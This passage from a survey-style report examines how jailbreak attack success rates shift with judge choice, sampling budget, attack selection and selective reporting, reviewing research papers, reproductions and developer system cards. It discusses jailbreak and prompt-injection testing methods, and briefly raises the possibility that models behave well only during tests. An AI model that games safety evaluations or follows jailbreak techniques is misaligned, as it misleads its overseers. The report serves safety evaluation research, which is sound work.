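|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 18% | 23% |

A developer choosing the most favorable judge would pick the rubric judge for Llama 2 and the classifier for Vicuna or Qwen3. Llama 2 has the lowest average and Vicuna the highest under each judge, so comparing all three models under any one judge gives the same order. Readers could get a different order from separate documents that use different judges. If Qwen3's developer reported 18% from the classifier and Llama 2's developer reported 45% from the keyword rule, Qwen3 would look much safer than Llama 2.

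Even when the same judge scores every model against the same attack, the choice of judge can change how the models rank. Llama 2 ranks as the least safe of the three against PAIR when the classifier scores the responses, with an ASR of 60% compared with 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3. With the rubric judge, it ranks as the safest, at 8% compared with 34% for Vicuna and 20% for Qwen3.

Leaving out attacks lowers the figure further. Under the rubric judge, three of the eight attacks never succeeded against Llama 2, so its developer could truthfully report an ASR of 0% against three published methods. Vicuna is much more vulnerable, but its developer could still report 0% for the story attack by using the classifier. Adding easy tests, such as the unchanged requests, also lowers the average. Including those requests reduces the overall ASR under the keyword rule from 68.3% to 62.1%.

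The keyword rule gives all three models their highest average ASRs, so a developer would be unlikely to report results with it. It could still suit researchers who want to show that a defense works. A defense that only taught a model to apologize before complying would greatly reduce the ASR under this rule without preventing any harm.

The budget can matter more than the judge. For unchanged requests to Llama 2, sampling 100 responses instead of one raises the ASR from 0% to 50%, even under the most favorable judge. For Vicuna, larger budgets raise the ASR from 32% to 66% for the story attack and from 16% to 64% for rewriting, so the average rises from 24% to 65%. The paper reports the Vicuna follow-up only under the rubric judge, so the lowest ASR for Vicuna across all combinations of judge, attack and budget is unknown.

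Attack settings leave just as much room for selective reporting. Llama-3.1-8B's developer could report an ASR of 0% under two thirds of the 36 settings, although 43% of the requests succeeded under at least one. The settings also affect which model looks safer. When the code leaves the text unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B has a lower ASR than Qwen3-0.6B for every number of examples, by 16 to 39 points. When the code disguises the text mildly, Llama-3.1-8B has a higher ASR for five of the six numbers of examples and ties on the sixth. The largest of these differences is only 5 points and could be due to chance, but Qwen's developer could still truthfully report 3% for its own model and 8% for Llama.

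Another way to lower the ASR is to require an attack to succeed consistently. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak only if it is judged harmful in every one of several evaluations. In their experiments on open models, going from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. The effect depended heavily on the judge's temperature. At zero, repeated verdicts agreed, so the stricter rule changed nothing. At 1, with ten evaluations, one attack's ASR was 32% instead of 86%. The exact figures call for caution because the paper gives the size of its evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

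The strict rule makes sense for filtering out lucky successes when comparing attacks. But it would make a developer's model look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one harmful response. The developer could lower the attack success rate (ASR) further by testing with prompts that had worked only once. When Monteuuis and colleagues accepted only prompts that had already succeeded ten times in a row, the ASR under the strict rule rose by 12 to 30 points.

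### How lenient judges became a concern

Researchers suspected that judges accept too much even before these experiments. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translated requests against GPT-4. The original paper had shown only the beginning of a response, which appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues read complete responses, they found them generally vacuous or incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues later found the same failure in much smaller models.

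Souly and colleagues argue that an attacker wants useful information, which requires a model both willing and able to provide it. Checking for refusals measures only willingness. To compare judges, they collected responses to 60 requests under 17 jailbreaks from four models, including one with no safety training because the other three rarely complied. Five people rated each response, and the researchers used the median rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the ground truth for 1,361 responses. The table shows five of the nine automated judges.

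| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Average error on responses that people rated above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Judge from the PAIR paper | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The refusal-phrase rule overstated harm by almost half the scale. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to reverse the human order. The StrongREJECT rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85.

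OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the other direction. It missed most of the harm in responses that were at least partly harmful, with an average error of 0.76 on them. An attack author would gain nothing from using it as the judge, but of the nine judges, it would make a developer's model look safest.

The researchers also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, which helps explain why many jailbreaks that avoid refusals still produce useless answers. They tested 37 jailbreaks on harmful requests to the model without safety training and on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, so neither model had a reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore overestimates the attacks it ranks highest by the most.

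Most of the jailbreaks were weak by this standard. On GPT-4o, 26 of the 37 had an average score below 0.2, but an attacker who used the most effective jailbreak for each request would have scored 0.95. So even with a strict, accurate judge, a developer can make its model look safe by reporting results for any one of the many weak jailbreaks.

### How accurate judges are

StrongREJECT's accuracy depends on which model follows its instructions. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, gave the instructions to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared their scores with StrongREJECT's human labels. The average error was between 0.24 and 0.39, whereas it was 0.08 in the original test, which used GPT-4o-mini. This is also a reason to doubt the rubric judge in the eight-attack experiment, since nobody had checked Qwen3-30B in that role.

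Davis and colleagues also tested a simpler judge, which gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a response complies with the request. They ran one attack against Qwen2-7B with three different judge models and got ASRs of 6%, 10% and 88%. Some of this difference may come from the attack, because each judge model also guided the attack in its own run. On human-labeled responses, the first two models missed 74% and 82% of the full answers to harmful requests. The third missed 30%, but it also counted 38% of plain refusals as successes.

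The paper proposes a judge that is given only the response, reconstructs the request it would answer, and then compares this with similar requests to see which best matches the original. The judge almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it underrates many real successes. On full answers to harmful requests, its average error was 0.43. Davis and colleagues consider this tendency to underrate useful against exaggerated attack results, but warn against using the judge alone to certify a model as safe. A developer who did so would benefit from each harmful answer the judge missed.

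For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models. They tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges' verdicts didn't solve the problem, because the judges often agreed on the wrong one.

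To save labeling costs, the researchers used only responses that a fifth judge had already marked as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people confirmed 1,437 of these and rejected 5,205, or 78%, although the text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. Selecting responses this way leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to difficult cases and doesn't mean that judges get half of a typical benchmark wrong.

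The selection also makes Schwinn and colleagues' correction of published results one-sided. They multiply a measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its supposed successes that people confirm. In one example, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest after this correction. But for single responses, the true rate is the measured rate times precision, divided by recall, the share of real successes that the judge finds. The data can't supply the true recall because any real successes that the fifth judge missed never got a label. Correcting for precision alone can only lower the ASR. This helps expose exaggerated attacks, but a developer that applied the correction to its own model could understate the risk.

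In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a recent test of frontier models, a panel of three automated judges agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts but missed 23.6% of the real successes. The panel missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If 30% of attacks really succeeded in each field and there were no false alarms, the measured attack success rate would be about 20% in biology and 27% in cybersecurity. A developer could get a lower figure by including more biology requests. The people who labeled the attempts were not subject experts, so some of the biology labels may be wrong.

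Other judges have more trouble with false alarms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its judges flagged 37.9% of safe responses and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges gave the same models attack success rates that differed by about 30%.

The choice of judge sometimes hardly affects the result. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave similar totals for 3,150 responses in ten languages. The two models may still have disagreed about individual responses, but a developer would have gained little by switching from one to the other.

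A judge's errors can also depend on the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper whose two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, would have had a sound reason to reject those judges, and doing so would have made its model look better.

### From small models to frontier systems

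Most experiments that vary the judge or the settings use small open models. Testing proprietary ones is expensive, and Monteuuis and colleagues avoided it because it would probably violate the providers' terms of service. Schwinn and colleagues add that providers change or withdraw models without notice and often suspend accounts that submit harmful requests.

The size of the effects may not carry over to more capable models or deployed systems. A small model that struggles with a rare language may translate a request instead of answering it, while a more capable model might refuse or give a real answer, which could shrink the 93-point gap between judges. Deployed systems may also have filters that stop most attacks. If an attack almost never succeeds, its ASR will be low under all accurate judges, so choosing among them can change it by only a few points.

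*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence on larger models. Zhang sent 400 HarmBench requests, without any attack, to six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the responses under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, from 4.8% to 21.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, and only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

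The judge prompt's wording also changed the ranking of models with similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under all six versions that told the judge to assess a response claim by claim, but less safe under two of the six that asked for an overall verdict. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version is best.

Much of this variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. Their harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points depending on the wording of the judge's instructions, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points. For chemical and biological requests, the range was 4.3 points, so a developer worried mainly about weapons would gain less from rewording the instructions than one would expect from the overall figures.

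When very few attacks succeed, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real successes it detects. Suppose a frontier system gives a harmful response to 0.5% of attacks, and the judge recognizes 80% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless responses. The measured ASR would be 2.4%, and about five in six of the measured successes would be false alarms. A developer who checked the flagged responses by hand could justifiably lower the figure to 0.4%. Finding the harmful responses that the judge missed would mean reading the other 97.6%, which is far more work and could only make the result worse.

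## What defense and attack papers report, and what reproductions find

Changing the judge or budget can move an attack success rate (ASR) by tens of points, so it matters which ones researchers use. Literature reviews give some counts of these choices, mostly for attack papers. One large project has also rerun published attacks to check the reported rates.

### The usual tests

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the requests and judges used to test 37 jailbreak methods, all from papers that were highly cited or appeared at leading conferences. At least 23 of the methods were tested on AdvBench, nine of them on only part of it, usually 50 requests. Another nine were tested only on requests their own researchers had put together. The refusal-phrase rule was used for 16 of the 37, fewer than half, although Huang and colleagues write that most papers use it. Few papers relied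 on it alone.

An earlier review in *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024. It lists 37 papers that judge responses with proprietary chat models such as GPT-4, 25 that check for refusal phrases and 22 that use human raters, with some papers in more than one group. Each team that checks for refusal phrases writes its own list. On one set of human-labeled responses, one team's list caught 4% of the real jailbreaks and another's caught 94%. A defense scored with the first list would look nearly perfect even if it blocked nothing.

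A new defense can be tested in far more ways than a paper can report. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gathers 19 attacks, 29 defenses and 19 judging methods in one framework. Even with a single model and a single set of requests, that makes 361 pairs of attack and judge, and whoever tests a new defense can also choose which of the 29 existing ones to compare it with. The choice of attacks can decide which defense performs best. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two broad comparisons, one of nine defenses against 19 attacks and one of nine defenses against nine attacks, and neither found a defense that was consistently best.

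There are no counts of how many defense papers measure over-refusal. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) states that defense papers rarely examine the trade-off between safety and over-refusal thoroughly, and cites three exceptions. Many papers instead check that the defended model still does well on general capability tests. A model could pass those tests and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

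Some newer papers report both how well a defense blocks attacks and how often it refuses harmless prompts, though the two examples here can't show whether this has become common. *TERM* (2026) plots average defense success and over-refusal for its own method and seven rivals, and its method comes out best on both measures for all three main models. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports over-refusal in an appendix. Its system at first refused no more harmless prompts than the undefended model, but refused 9.6% of them after it had built up rules against four families of attack.

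### Errors at each stage of a test

Beyer and colleagues go through the whole procedure, from the requests to the judge, and measure how much several overlooked details matter.

They first point out that most benchmarks have between 100 and 500 harmful requests and that researchers often use fewer, citing papers with subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159. Many authors don't explain how they picked the subset. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Small samples especially favor defenses that look perfect, because the true rate could still be as high as 7% after no successes in 50 requests.

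Errors in running the attack are harder to notice. Beyer and colleagues ran a common automated attack on Llama 2 with and without correct handling of an invisible spacing token that the model puts at the start of its responses. The ASR was 91% with correct handling and 63% without it. On Llama 3.1, reasonable versions of the same attack gave rates from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the standing instructions lowered the rate to 47%. These mistakes may not produce an error message. An attack author would probably keep looking for the problem after getting 47%, which a defense author would have less reason to do.

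A defense can also score better when the test attacks resemble the one it was trained against. The HarmBench researchers trained a model called R2D2 to withstand one attack. It also resisted similar attacks but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. Separately, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how stronger attacks designed against particular defenses often defeat them later. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found an effect that stronger attacks would not reveal. With the attack, prompts, defense and judge all fixed, the defense had a statistically significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on what text it could read during scoring.

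For the judging stage, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored more than five million responses with two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and a small model trained for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's judge gave lower attack success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the gap between the judges differed by up to 25 points for specific attacks and up to 24 points across models. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral model. This is a problem for defense papers, which typically compare a modified model with its original. If a defense changes a model's style of answering, it may also change how often the judge makes mistakes, and the difference would then look like an effect of the defense. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

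Their recommendations follow from these problems:

- use larger benchmarks, and run them in full or on a subset fixed in advance
- document details such as templates and numerical precision
- compare attacks at equal effort or at equal success
- report over-refusal together with safety
- use several judges, and check by hand, on perhaps 100 responses, that they work for the new method
- sample several responses under realistic settings instead of taking only the model's most likely one

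Running full benchmarks and using several judges would reduce selective reporting the most, because they leave authors fewer choices about what to report. The other steps mainly reduce noise and error.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. The attack in their experiments needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each request, so larger benchmarks would shut out poorly funded teams. Fifty requests can be enough when an effect is large. Judges are imperfect but improving, and language may be too ambiguous for a fully objective measure. Research on image generation advanced quickly despite badly flawed metrics. They add that models might learn to behave well during tests, in which case studying their internal workings might be a better use of effort than refining the tests.

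The comparison with image generation is reassuring for researchers, who can find out over several years which ideas work. It is much less helpful to a hospital choosing a model, because the hospital needs the rate itself to be roughly accurate when it makes the choice.

### Two readings of one defense paper

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trains models to reason about its safety rules before they answer. It reports that o1, a model trained this way, gives fewer harmful answers and refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. Beyer and colleagues checked how well public benchmark results support this for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating some of the values by measuring a chart.

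The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Lower rates are better in every row.

| Measure | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on StrongREJECT, automated judge | 12.5% | 21.1% | 0.004 |
| ASR on StrongREJECT, human check | 8% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts | 7.2% | 11.2% | 0.12 |

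The main text reports the automated result, in which Claude gave harmful answers well over one and a half times as often as o1. Someone who reads only the main text won't see that the human ratings, which are in an appendix, make the two models look about equally hard to jailbreak.

Switching to the human ratings would have lowered o1's ASR from 12.5% to 8%, but it would also have cut o1's lead over Claude from 8.6 points to 2, because the automated judge had overstated both models' ASRs, Claude's by more. Which ratings favor a developer therefore depends on whether it wants to advertise a low ASR or a large lead.

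The reanalysis's p-value of 0.38 doesn't show that the models are equal. With Beyer and colleagues' standard error, the human ratings are compatible with anything from o1 being 2.5 points worse to its being 6.5 points better. Their test also treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models faced the same requests. Comparing the models request by request could detect smaller differences, but it would require the individual verdicts.

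The paper is open about its weak spots. Guan and colleagues published the human check themselves, and Beyer and colleagues name the paper among the few that report over-refusal and statistical uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues also consider its overall findings sound, because OpenAI ran larger tests on internal datasets. Those datasets aren't public, so outsiders can't check that part of the evidence.

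### Thirty attacks rerun

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns published attacks into runnable code. One language model reads the attack paper and writes a specification, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program against the specification line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The system then runs the attack with the same requests, target model, settings and judge as the attack paper, as far as possible. If a paper reported several results, Fang and colleagues used the one for the most recent GPT model in the main results table.

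One reproduction study covered 30 attacks, 22 with the original code as a guide and eight from the papers' text alone. The published success rates average 84.0%, and the reproduced rates average 84.3%. For individual attacks, the two rates differed by nearly 6 percentage points on average. One attack's reproduced rate was 16 points lower than its published rate, and another's was 20 points higher.

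The averages match closely partly because the procedure was one-sided. If a reproduction fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the system made an extra attempt to find and fix the cause. It did this for six attacks. Four others ended up more than 10 points above their published rates and got no extra attempt, although the largest excess arose partly because the reproduction retried more persistently than the original. Without the fixes, the average would have been one or two points below the published average, which is still hard to reconcile with widespread invention or gross exaggeration of results.

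The project mainly tests whether the published number is right for the published setting. Its results are weaker evidence about selective reporting, because rerunning a hand-picked test mostly reproduces the published result.

Changing the test setting had much larger effects. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate on GPT-4o was 74.5%, not far below the published rates, most of which came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Results on three other models show how much success rates depend on the target.

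| Target | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% (six attacks) | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% (15 attacks) | 82% |

One of the attacks had a published success rate of 92% on GPT-4o. Under the common protocol, it reached 100% on one model, 94% on GPT-5.1 and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. GPT-4o was a standard target, so it may not have been chosen for being easy to attack.

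Which type of attack works best depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the target's responses succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variants. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for adaptive attacks and 50.9% for random variants. A defense paper that used only adaptive attacks on GPT-5.1 would report about half the attack success rate of one that used only random variants, making the model look safer.

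For five attacks, Fang and colleagues also compared versions built from the text alone with versions built from the text and the original code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was almost 49 points. They had chosen some of the five because the reproductions did unusually well, so the typical difference is probably smaller. But a defense author who rebuilds an attack from its description may unknowingly test against a weakened version, which would make the defense look more effective than it is.

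So far the system reproduces only attacks, so it provides no comparable check on the rates that defense papers report. Fang and colleagues list defenses as future work in their conference slides.

Stricter scoring lowers attack success rates far more than rerunning the attacks does. For *GuidedBench*, Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of 200 harmful requests of what a useful answer must contain. Some of the ten attacks they tested had reported success rates above 90%, but the best averaged about 30%. That 30% is an average score, not the share of requests that succeeded, because an answer with half of the required items counts as half a success. The requests and target models also differed from those in the original papers, and the top attack ran on only two of the five models. Part of the drop surely reflects lenient judging in the original papers, but the comparison can't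 show how much.

### Innocent explanations and publication bias

Cost is the most obvious innocent reason for a narrow set of tests, and it explains small subsets of requests and short lists of attacks quite well. It doesn't explain missing over-refusal tests, which need only one response per prompt. Nor does it explain the use of a single judge, since Beyer and colleagues note that judging costs little compared with running attacks or training a defense. These two gaps are therefore stronger evidence of selective reporting, though habit could also explain both.

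Huang and colleagues suspect that much of this is habit. Earlier papers used AdvBench with the refusal-phrase rule, so later papers had to do the same to get comparable numbers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It examined 31 safety benchmarks, 12 of them about jailbreaks, and found that only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification. Benchmarks with prominent authors and ready-to-run code gained citations faster, but code quality made no detectable difference. Papers can cite a benchmark without using it, but the pattern is consistent with researchers choosing benchmarks that are well known and run on the first try.

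Copying an earlier protocol has an advantage, because a team that adopts the standard test hasn't picked it after seeing its own results. But a standard test can make everyone's results look better than they should, which gives newcomers a reason not to be the first to switch to a harder one.

Journals and conferences add further pressures. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), which audits keyword-scored tests of defenses, including its authors' own earlier results, prints their replies to reviewers. The authors shortened the paper to 15 pages, removed a table, and answered a comment about novelty by explaining that their contribution was an audit, not a new algorithm. This is only one exchange about one paper, but it shows how a result can be cut to save space and why researchers might prefer proposing a new defense to checking an old one.

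Publication bias arises when studies with impressive results are more likely to be published than equally careful studies with dull ones. It can mislead readers even if every published paper reports all of its results. Suppose twenty teams each invent a defense that does nothing and test it once, with 100 requests to a model whose true ASR is 30%. By chance, the lowest of the twenty results will be around 21%. If only that team writes a paper, it can report its test in full and the defense will still seem to prevent almost a third of successful attacks.

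Published attack rates are consistent with such a filter. Only two of the 30 in *Jailbreak Foundry* are below 50%. But the rates could also be high because researchers keep improving an attack until it works and aren't expected to write up the early versions. Reproduced rates closely match the published ones, which suggests that lucky runs aren't the main reason the numbers are so high, at least for attacks. Reproductions don't cover unpublished attacks that failed on most models, or unpublished defenses that made no difference. Surveys leave these out too, because they start from published work, and the list compiled by Huang and colleagues starts from the most successful part of it. Counting the missing studies would require a record made before the results were known, such as a preregistration.

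## What developers' system cards report and leave out

Reviewers of a defense paper can ask for another benchmark or a second judge. System cards don't go through this kind of review, and apart from some legal duties, developers decide which tests to include. The cards report plenty of jailbreak testing, but much of it relies on private tests that outsiders can't repeat or use to compare companies.

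### Shared benchmarks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares what developers reported about seven well-known models. One table lists nine capability benchmarks, including science questions and programming tasks. Another lists nine benchmarks of safety and "responsible AI", a broader category that includes bias and factual accuracy. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are the only general jailbreak benchmarks among them. Counting the entries gives these totals:

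| Model (developer) | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety and responsible-AI benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large (Mistral) | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

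Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability cells (57%) but only 5 of the 63 safety cells (8%). GPT-5.2's single safety entry is StrongREJECT, which no developer reported for any of the other six models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek publish scores on tests that their rivals also use, so general secrecy can't explain why they reported so few of the safety benchmarks. Secrecy might explain xAI's missing scores, since Grok 4.1 has no entries in either table.

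The tables don't include developers' own tests. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run internal evaluations and have people attack their models, but rarely report results on shared benchmarks. A developer with all nine safety cells empty could still have published a long chapter on jailbreaks.

The two tables also treat updated tests differently. A developer gets credit for MMLU, a general knowledge test, if it reports the original or either of two variants, but a developer that replaces StrongREJECT with a harder private test gets an empty cell. This makes the safety table look somewhat emptier than it would if both tables treated updated tests the same way, although a private replacement is also less useful for comparing models.

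An empty cell can also mean that a company left out its own test. MakeMePay, one of the nine, comes from OpenAI's public collection, but OpenAI didn't report it for GPT-5.2. Companies evidently stop using their own tests too, which looks more like changing habits than an effort to hide something.

Disclosure in general has also declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The main gaps concern training data, computing resources and what happens after release, so the fall is only background evidence about how companies report jailbreak results. The average can also change when the index covers different companies or uses stricter criteria.

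### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two jailbreak tests. The static test is a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models wrote when OpenAI instructed them to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In the multi-turn test, the attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers.

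For the multi-turn test, OpenAI plots how often the model withstands all n attempts, for a range of n. If each attempt counts as one response, this equals one minus the attack success rate (ASR) at a budget of n responses. Publishing the whole curve prevents OpenAI from reporting only a flattering budget, a choice that can change a result by tens of points.

OpenAI scores multi-turn responses by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request, which is close to StrongREJECT's standard for a useful answer. But OpenAI's description of the two tests doesn't identify the judge or give its error rates, so readers can't tell whether the judge scores Astra's style of answering more leniently than an older model's.

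OpenAI ran both tests without the filters that protect the public product, which should make Astra look worse than the system most people use. A developer that only wanted a low ASR would have kept the filters on. OpenAI says its production classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but the jailbreak section includes no measurement of this effect.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The description of the jailbreak tests doesn't include which level of caution applied, and a stricter level would presumably raise the refusal rate.

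The comparison models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are both from OpenAI. No rival's model appears in the jailbreak section, although OpenAI published a direct comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its 2024 paper on deliberative alignment.

#### A test set built from old failures

OpenAI reports high refusal rates on the static test for Astra and lower ones for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this difference may come from how OpenAI collected the prompts.

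Suppose an older and a newer model are equally robust. Each gives a harmful answer to 30% of a large pool of prompts, and the two fail independently. If a tester keeps only the prompts that worked on the older model, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on 30%, so the newer model will look far safer even though it is no more robust.

The real case is milder because the attackers targeted several past models, and related models often fail on the same prompts. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its card, saying the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. But it doesn't estimate how much of Astra's lead this accounts for, and outsiders can't do so without the prompts.

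Half the static prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra could not do well on those prompts simply by having learned that attacker's habits. However, the attacker could still have aimed at weaknesses that only the older models had.

The multi-turn test is less exposed to this bias because its attackers can adjust to whichever model they face. OpenAI reports an improvement on this test too, against held-out attackers that it describes as quite different from those used in training. This result is better evidence that Astra is more robust than its predecessors.

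#### Over-refusal and other measures

To check for over-refusal, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures. The chart doesn't use the jailbreak prompts, but the result makes it unlikely that Astra became more robust by refusing indiscriminately, at least at its normal level of caution.

The nearby results on prompt injection are scored differently. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over an AI agent. OpenAI's internal test averaged results per query, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. The security company Gray Swan ran a different test with Astra's safeguards on and counted an attack as successful if it worked within 15 attempts. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5%.

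The two tests used different attacks, but how successes are counted also affects the results. If 0.21% of independent attempts succeed, about 3% of attackers will succeed within 15 attempts. Readers comparing figures within this one chapter therefore have to check the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, which partly reflect the distinction between a model and a deployed system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for access to Mythos.

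In the summary of its September 2026 card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is the result of a search, whereas OpenAI's figures are rates. The finding's value depends on how many people searched, how long they had and what Anthropic counts as critical. A system could have many minor jailbreaks but no critical one, or a low ASR despite one disastrous failure.

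The general safety tests in the same summary concern Mythos 5.1. The model responded badly to harmful requests in a single message a little more often than its recent predecessors, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions Anthropic adds on its website improved the results. The jailbreak finding and the single-turn finding involve at least two configurations, so they can't be read together as facts about one product.

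Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but also that its filters still block some harmless uses. Counting only the model's refusals would therefore underestimate how much harmless use the whole system blocks.

Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used similar wording. Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" and reported very low rates of over-refusal. Both summaries compare the new models only with earlier Claude models, so they can't show whether Claude is harder to jailbreak than GPT.

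Anthropic's system cards tend to contain more than OpenAI's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major system cards, complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model lacked much of what Anthropic's cards included. A longer card leaves less out, but it also gives press release writers more results to choose from.

### Google and xAI

The evidence here on Google and xAI is older and more limited. Stanford HAI's table had no entries for Gemini 3 or Grok 4.1 on any of its nine safety benchmarks. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 review from the research organization FAR.AI, found that the card for Gemini 1.5 reported only tests with safeguards in place and gave limited detail about methods and results.

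This evidence does not show how the two companies test for jailbreaks now, since both have released newer models and the table would not include any private tests. xAI's release also lacked the usual capability scores, so its empty columns are weak evidence that the company was hiding bad safety results in particular.

### A year of changes in OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, used StrongREJECT as its jailbreak test. Promptfoo, a company that makes security tests for AI, quotes a score of 0.878 for the Instant version in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* and treats it as support for its own finding that jailbreaks worked.

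By September 2026, the jailbreak section of the Astra card had the static and multi-turn tests instead. The format changed again in each of the next three cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a jailbreak section with only one subsection, on multi-turn attacks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, doesn't divide its jailbreak section at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks in two places among its safeguards against the most serious risks.

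| Model | Date of card | Jailbreak testing |
|---|---|---|
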